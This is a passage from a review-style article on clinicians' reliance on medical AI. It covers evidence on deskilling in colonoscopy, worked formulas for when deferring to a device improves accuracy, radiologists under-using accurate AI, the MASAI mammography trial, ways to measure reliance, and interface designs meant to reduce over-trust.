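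Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the endoscopists might have changed their habits instead. The researchers' own explanation is closer to this than their title suggests. They propose that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which describes a loss of effort. Endoscopists could presumably reverse that by deciding to look harder, which would not restore a lost skill.

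van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied in a letter to the journal that clinicians may be redirecting their skill to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, which is compatible with this view. They are too rare, however, for the study to have detected a moderate change. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń's team said that it had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

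### Other studies of unaided detection

Two other studies measured how well endoscopists perform without AI after using it, and neither found a decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a hospital in Yokohama that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

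| Study | When endoscopists worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On other days, while AI was in use | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | In other rooms, while AI was in use | Did not decline over three years |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | After AI was gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | After AI was gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

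The Norwegian result for experienced endoscopists is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it counts against a loss as large as the Polish one but not a smaller one. The measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not show a decline in detecting them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist only while endoscopists are using AI on other patients. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

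The Yokohama study is the closer test, because its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI. But people may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In a letter about the study, Henry and East (2026) noted that endoscopists had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that AI might distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Yokohama team answered that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to matter much, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. Such a difference is the more likely explanation, but it also means that the patients were imperfectly matched, which makes the study's reassuring result less secure.

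On the evidence up to late 2026, using AI may make some endoscopists worse at searching without it, but nobody has shown that it destroys their ability to search.

### Skills that never form

Trainee endoscopists who have always worked with AI may never develop the skills that experienced endoscopists can lose. Some researchers call this *never-skilling* and distinguish it from *deskilling*, the loss of an existing skill, and *mis-skilling*, in which a person learns the AI's errors as if they were correct. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

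The most direct evidence goes against the fear that using AI erodes skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. The AI-trained group also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss, and appeared to spend about a minute longer looking.

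This result is less firm than the 6,000 patients make it look, because it compares only three AI-trained endoscopists with three others, and they were not randomly assigned to their training. Even if all three AI-trained endoscopists had outperformed all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The seven inexperienced endoscopists in Norway improved while they had AI but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards, and three of them did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

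Trainees may also learn unusually well from a polyp detector, because it draws a box around a growth while they are looking at it and they can immediately see what made the growth suspicious. Software that supplies a diagnosis, by contrast, gives them the answer without the work of reaching it. The early-stage residents who doubted wrong risk estimates but acted on them anyway show what can happen when doctors lack the skill, although AI was not the reason they lacked it.

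For medical students, the case rests mostly on argument. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* which warned that students who learn with language models risk all three problems. A convincing test would compare students who learned with and without such models by examining both groups without them. Calafiore describes an editorial that raises the same concern about trainee endoscopists, whose weaknesses AI might hide until they have to work without it.

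### Measurement and opinion

People have written about skill loss far more than they have measured it. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one, and classed it as an early signal. The review omits the Yokohama and Norwegian studies, which were already available and found no loss.

Other reviews mix skill loss with over-reliance. A summary of *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a scoping review by Heudel, Crochet and Filori (2026), lists three pieces of "concrete deskilling evidence": the Polish study, a 12% rise in false-positive recalls when AI misled radiologists, and pathologists reversing more than 30% of their diagnoses under time pressure. Wrong prompts misled the radiologists while they were using the AI, but researchers have to remove the AI to measure skill loss.

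Surveys and interviews record what clinicians expect. Scientific American reported a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Some of the seven German hospital physicians whom Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed also expected deskilling. Clinicians may notice changes in their own work before researchers do, but news coverage of the Polish study may also have influenced their expectations.

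### When users can no longer judge the case

Even modest skill loss would make over-trust worse, because a user needs skill to see that the output is wrong. In the earlier worked example, a physician who caught 80% of errors had reason to check as long as the wrist software was wrong on more than 1.25% of films. If the physician falls out of practice and catches only 40%, that threshold doubles to 2.5%. A physician whose software is wrong on 2% of films would then have good reason to stop checking.

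| Physician | Errors caught per 1,000 films | Errors undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, checks 90% of films | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Out of practice, checks 90% | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Out of practice, no longer checks | 0 | 20 |

With each step down the table, the physician also loses some of the practice that might restore the skill. Unless missed fractures are discovered later, the number of software errors the physician notices would fall from about 14 per 1,000 films to none, even though the software had not changed.

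## When is it right to defer to the device?

When a device outperforms its user, rejecting its output harms patients too. A physician who dismisses a correct "fracture" label sends the patient home without a splint, just as one who accepts a false "normal" does. Researchers miss this harm if they count only the device errors that users fail to catch. The medical reference service epocrates summarised a blunt version of the argument for deferring, that physician supervision may sometimes make a model's results worse.

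### How accurate are a user and a device together?

Suppose a device is right in a share *q* of cases. The user accepts a share *a* of its right outputs and corrects a share *r* of its wrong ones. Together they reach the right answer in this share of cases:

q × a + (1 − q) × r

The table compares two imaginary readers. The trusting reader accepts 98% of right outputs and corrects 25% of wrong ones, while the sceptical reader accepts 88% and corrects 60%.

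| Device alone | Trusting reader with device | Sceptical reader with device |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95.8% | 87.2% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| 78% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| 70% | 76.1% | 79.6% |

The sceptical reader catches more than twice as many of the device's errors, but is less accurate overall when the device is right 90% of the time. At that rate, the sceptical reader's extra rejections of right output lower accuracy by 9 percentage points, and the extra corrections raise it by only 3.5. The two readers are equally accurate when *q*, the proportion of outputs that are right, is about 0.78. In most of the reader studies that planted errors, the advice was wrong more than about 22% of the time, so those studies favour a degree of scepticism that would lower accuracy with a better device.

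A user improves on the device only if corrections outnumber mistaken rejections, so (1 − q) × r must exceed q × (1 − a). The trusting reader meets this condition when the device is right less than about 93% of the time, and the sceptical reader when it is right less than about 83% of the time. With a device that is right 97% of the time, even the trusting reader wrongly rejects about 19 outputs per 1,000 and corrects only about eight errors, so patients would receive more correct diagnoses if the reader never overruled the device.

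### When one error is worse than the other

So far, every error has counted the same. If following a wrong output is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the two readers break even when

q / (1 − q) = 3.5 × k

| Harm from following a wrong output, compared with rejecting a right one | The trusting reader does less harm if the device is right more than |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 64% of the time |
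| Equally bad | 78% of the time |
| Twice as bad | 88% of the time |
| Ten times as bad | 97% of the time |

The break-even point therefore depends on the device's output. If a physician follows a false "normal", a fracture goes untreated, while rejecting a true "normal" leads to a needless splint. The harms are reversed for a "fracture" label, so a physician should accept "fracture" on weaker evidence than "normal".

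In the earlier example of 100 patients with pain over the scaphoid, about 91% of the "normal" labels were right. The trusting reader would make fewer errors with those labels, but the sceptical reader would do better if a missed fracture were more than about three times as bad as a needless splint, which seems likely.

### Radiologists who underused a better AI

The best evidence of under-reliance among clinicians comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023). In this experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimated probabilities, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the pooled judgement of five chest specialists.

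The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although its only input was the X-ray. But its predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their estimates moved closer to the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combined the two sources:

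log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who weighed both sources correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% probability, and the AI's prediction favours it by 16 to 1. The correct combined probability is 80%, but a radiologist with these weights would arrive at about 38%.

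Giving the AI too little weight would reduce its benefit, but it cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse. In the model, this happens because of double counting. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both had used the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and thinks a finding is likely, and the AI then gives it a probability of 40%. The radiologist takes this as further support because 40% is higher than the finding's usual frequency. But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account and is lower than the radiologist's estimate, which is a reason to lower that estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

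*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people put too much weight on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. This is compatible with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, because a person can give an AI too little weight overall and still shift towards its answer when it is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. Given how radiologists actually used the AI, most cases should go to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If missing a finding was very harmful, the best policy involved a radiologist in about half the cases, usually without the AI's prediction. Under such a policy, the hospital decides in advance when to defer to the AI, instead of leaving that decision to each radiologist.

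The study used an academic AI model from 2019, and radiologists saw only 50 examples of its output before they started. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with its help. The study's reference standard was the pooled opinion of five specialists, which may be wrong, although the main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

### Physicians and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger gap between a model and the people using it. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who could use it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources.

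The physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%, so they did not necessarily lose 16 points by refusing to defer. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs during the test. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which takes a language model seconds and a physician much longer. GPT-4's result came from three runs through the same six cases, so its advantage over physicians without AI could be from 2 to 30 points.

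Later trials found more benefit from AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial by Goh's team, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but took longer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, did not show this either, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

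In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, later updated with 2026 models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases drawn from real requests for a specialist's opinion. Physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested in the chat. Adding those steps would have made their plans better than both the plans they wrote and the AI's. This is fairly direct evidence of under-reliance, although the calculation adds only the AI's good suggestions, which a physician would have to recognise.

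### The wider evidence on teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them not medical, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

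| Better performer alone | Team compared with the better performer |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 standard deviations |
| AI | −0.54 standard deviations |

One set of experiments in the analysis suggests why. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the formula's terms, the people classifying birds probably accepted more of the right advice, corrected more of the wrong advice, or both.

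These figures may understate how well experienced clinicians work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Teams in those conditions did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (+0.12), while teams in the other conditions did slightly worse (−0.17). Both estimates are uncertain, and none of the experiments tested the effect of feedback directly. Many clinicians receive little feedback or receive it late, so the conditions without it may still resemble much of medicine.

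An abstract reposted in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies. AI could improve clinicians' performance, especially that of junior clinicians, but here too the combination rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that AI should be judged by whether physicians perform better with it than without it, rather than by how it compares with them on its own, because regulators require human oversight. AI looks better by that standard. A 2025 review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of healthy patients with AI and 82% without it, though it found that the overall difference was not statistically significant. A hospital needs this comparison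 to decide whether to buy a device, but it also needs to know how well the device performs alone to decide when staff should overrule it.

### Deferring in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a limited form of deference on real patients. In its AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to the usual two. The screening programme therefore deferred to the AI on how many radiologists should read each mammogram, but at least one still read every mammogram.

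Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

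The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women, because some of the additional cancers found with AI might never have harmed them. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help many of these women.

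When these results appeared in early 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. MASAI supports replacing many second readings with AI, but it did not test what happens when the remaining radiologist simply accepts the AI's opinion.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

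Researchers need to measure reliance to tell whether users defer too much or too little, but they do not agree on how to measure it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. The choice of measure matters because one person's behaviour can look very different depending on which is used.

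Suppose the wrist software is right on 90 of 100 films. A physician working alone would be right on 75 of those 90 and on six of the other ten. After seeing the software's labels, the physician switches to its answer on 12 of the 15 films where switching corrects an error, and on three of the six where it introduces one.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answers that match the software's | 94 of 100 |
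| Disagreements in which the physician switched | 15 of 21 |
| Right advice adopted when the physician was wrong | 12 of 15 |
| Wrong advice resisted when the physician was right | 3 of 6 |
| Final accuracy | 90% |
| Accuracy if the physician had always sided with the right answer | 96% |

The software raised the physician's accuracy from 81% to 90%, but the software alone would also have scored 90%. None of the first four measures shows this.

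Trust questionnaires would add little, because a high score could be a good sign or a bad one. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who scored higher on a scale that included trust in the AI were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) but also over-relied slightly more (0.22).

Agreement rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. In a study of 102,059 virtual consultations, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, warns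 that this figure does not measure accuracy, because the clinicians saw the list before choosing.

A large hospital study shows how ambiguous agreement with AI can be. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read scans for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year after the hospital system introduced it, and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Radiologists who rarely opened the AI's alerts agreed with its flags about as often as those who examined them most (81% in both groups), so the same rate of agreement can result from very different habits.

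Switching rates, such as the reliance level γ, count good and bad switches together. The physician's rate would still have been 15 in 21 if the physician had made all six harmful switches and only nine of the helpful ones, but accuracy would then have been 84%.

Separate rates for right and wrong advice solve that problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls them relative AI-reliance (here 12 of 15, or 80%) and relative self-reliance (3 of 6, or 50%). The rates require a record of the physician's first opinion, and they often depend on very few cases. With six films in the second group, one different decision would change the rate by 17 percentage points. The rates also don't account for how often each situation occurs or how much harm each error does.

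**Comparison with an ideal decision-maker** shows how much better a user could have done with the same information. *Explain To Decide* (2023) cites a warning against interpreting reliance measures without such a benchmark. The 96% in the table is too demanding, because some films may contain no clue about whether the physician or the device is right. Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who knows only what the researchers recorded about each case, which is a fairer standard. But a physician may also have pressed on the patient's wrist to find where it hurt. If the researchers did not record that, a sensible rejection of the device's advice might be counted as a mistake.

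The measures also reflect different ideas of what "appropriate" means. Raees and Papangelis do not consider it appropriate for users to accept everything from an accurate AI, because such users are merely complying. With a device that is right 97% of the time, however, accepting everything would give better results than either reader achieved in the earlier example. Telling right output from wrong is a valuable skill, but a user who lacks it may do best by deferring.

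### What average accuracy hides

The case for deference depends on *q*, which is usually an average over many patients. A device can have a better average than its users and still do more harm if its rare errors are severe. Suppose a physician makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients, each causing one unit of harm. A device makes 50, of which three cause 50 units each and the rest cause one. The device does almost twice as much harm (197 units against 100). A small trial could easily miss the severe errors. Even if none occurred among 300 patients, their true rate could be as high as 1%.

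In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or treatment. A physician who makes a plan before reading the AI's advice has a good chance of noticing an omission, but one who starts from the AI's plan may miss it because nothing in the plan looks wrong.

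A device can also be much less accurate on new groups of patients. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, that AI is more likely to be biased if its training data do not represent the patients it is used on. The neural network in the radiographers' experiment, for example, did much worse on X-rays from a new hospital. A radiographer who deferred to it there because of its earlier results would have used the wrong value of *q*.

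The value can also change within one hospital, for example when it buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. Brady and colleagues recommend monitoring AI for such drifts in accuracy. If a device's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, the trusting reader's results would fall by 14.6 percentage points and the sceptical reader's by 5.6. The trusting reader would also correct fewer of the new errors, and so be less likely to notice the decline.

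When many people defer to one device, they share its errors. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of cancers get past both of them. If both defer to a device that misses 10%, they miss the same 10%. The real difference is smaller, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. But a fault in a widely used product could affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, while a radiologist's bad habit affects only their own patients.

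People and AI also tend to make different errors, which is a reason to keep both. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined humans and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. This benefit depends on the humans reaching their own diagnoses. A hospital that lets a good device decide many cases therefore still needs some people who read cases without it, if only to detect when the device is no longer accurate.

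## Which designs and training reduce over-trust?

A remedy for over-trust can also make users reject more right output. With *q*, *a* and *r* as before (the device's accuracy, the share of its right outputs that users accept and the share of its wrong ones that they correct), a remedy improves overall accuracy only if

(1 − q) × gain in r > q × loss in a

When a remedy makes users reject an additional 1% of a device's correct outputs, they must also correct more of its wrong outputs to keep overall accuracy from falling. If the device is wrong in 25% of cases, as in many experiments, they must correct an additional 3% of its wrong outputs. If it is wrong in 3% of cases, they must correct about an additional 32%. A good remedy therefore makes users doubt the device mainly when it is wrong.

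### Explanations

If a device shows its reasons, users might notice when the reasons are bad. In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heat map.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists classify 15 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Each mammogram had two suggestions, one for each breast, and 8 of the 30 were deliberately wrong. In one part of the study, some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could also open a heat map, and others could open a heat map and a chart of features such as the lesion's shape and density. Across the study, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The explanations made no significant difference.

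Radiologists opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. They opened the heat map in 83% of cases and kept it open for about 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds per mammogram. But a senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, so they could not reveal a flaw in a model's reasoning.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer test of heat maps. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from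 a baseline of 73%, as reported by The Hospitalist.

| | AI output alone | AI output with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the biased models were looking in the wrong place, but the heat maps did little to help.

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the device is wrong and the user recognises the difference. For example, if a pneumonia model's heat map highlights the ribs, the clinician has to realise that the ribs have nothing to do with pneumonia, suspect that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and then diagnose the patient without its help. Otherwise, the clinician knows only that the software has given a reason. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence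 and do not judge each one by its content.

Later studies have mostly found that heat maps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second gain could be due to chance. Outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no clear benefit from adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to an AI's answer.

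Language models can produce written explanations that physicians can compare with the facts of the case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work through 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | Accuracy compared with no AI (points) | Share who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
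|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors, but those who saw it followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a diagnosis alone. Among cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. It was also three times as long as the plain diagnosis.

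The experiment gives more reason for caution about lists of diagnoses. A list of five can look complete, so a physician may choose from it without considering other diagnoses. But the size of this effect is uncertain because GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in each format.

Physicians can also check the sources a language model cites. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each question, they saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

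| | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

A supportive source was weak evidence that the model was right. The published figures imply that physicians saw support for about 85% of the model's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, so finding support should have slightly less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the physicians whose own answer had been right gave it up.

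Chanda and colleagues did not include a group that saw the model's answers without sources, so the citations may not have caused these changes. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been less critical of its sources.

### Warnings about individual cases

A device could show the user how likely its output is to be wrong, instead of explaining that output. The best clinical test of this approach is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three cases. All the physicians had training in AI, but in the team's earlier trial such training had not stopped physicians from following wrong advice.

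Half the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. They saw a percentage and a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. But the result combines flawed and sound cases, so the aids may also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice. It also combines the two aids, so it is unclear whether the accuracy figure had any effect.

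Another experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), tested such aids separately. In it, 272 lay people predicted whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000. The AI's predictions were correct for 80% of the individuals.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
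| The prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the overall figure, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. To calculate the AI's accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into categories, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the relevant category.

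Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use these results in *Beyond Confidence Scores* to recommend that clinical software show its performance on similar past cases. This makes sense in the wrist clinic, where the overall figure of 97% doesn't show how well the software detects scaphoid fractures. For patients with pain over the scaphoid, the software could instead report that 91% of its "normal" labels had been right. But the experiment does not firmly show that such a figure works better than an overall one. The difference was only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance with about 50 people per group, and the AI's ordinary confidence score did at least as well.

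A hospital would also have to decide which past cases count as similar. Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer patients, so their accuracy estimates are less certain. If the software was right for 91 of 100 similar patients, its true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%. If it was right for 9 of 10, its true accuracy could be as low as 55%.

### When the warning is wrong

Behzad and colleagues also tested misleading signals. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. Its confidence and its accuracy for similar people were appropriately low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. The table compares the odds that participants followed the wrong prediction with the odds for those who saw only the prediction.

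| Signal | When it was low | When it was misleadingly high |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in this prediction | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy for similar people | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

The two effects roughly cancelled out, and neither signal significantly reduced how often people followed wrong predictions overall. The clearest benefit was that the odds of people accepting right predictions about doubled, so in this experiment the signals did more to correct under-reliance than over-reliance.

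When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the figure for similar cases were more likely to follow its errors than people who saw no signal, so it is misleading for Gurney and colleagues to describe the figure as especially valuable in those cases. It may have done less harm than the confidence score, but that difference could be chance.

A warning signal also changes which outputs people check. Suppose a user who used to check a share *m* of all outputs now checks only those with a warning, and warnings appear on a share *s* of the device's errors. If the user checks as thoroughly as before, fewer errors get through only when *s* is greater than *m*. With a signal that flags 70% of errors, a user who used to check 10% of outputs would miss fewer errors, while one who used to check 90% would save a lot of time but miss more.

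The traffic light in the 2026 trial probably flagged errors more reliably than it would in a clinic. The researchers had written the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason to expect the same errors from the other three models. Models trained on similar material may share many real errors, and the traffic light would then show green beside them.

### Deciding before the advice appears

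Users who commit to an answer before seeing the device's output cannot use that output in place of their own search. If the two answers differ, they also have a clear reason to look again.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea and two related ones with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave advice with an explanation. In the three "forcing" designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

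| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, though people still did much worse on the AI's errors than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Forcing people to think raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy fell by about five points, from 72% to 67%, though this is a rough estimate from the averages. With these effects, the designs would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would lower overall accuracy by almost four points.

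The participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Across designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A manufacturer that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or clicking a button. The button looks like a weak safeguard for clinicians. Radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's study also had to click to see each suggestion. They clicked in 84% of cases, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

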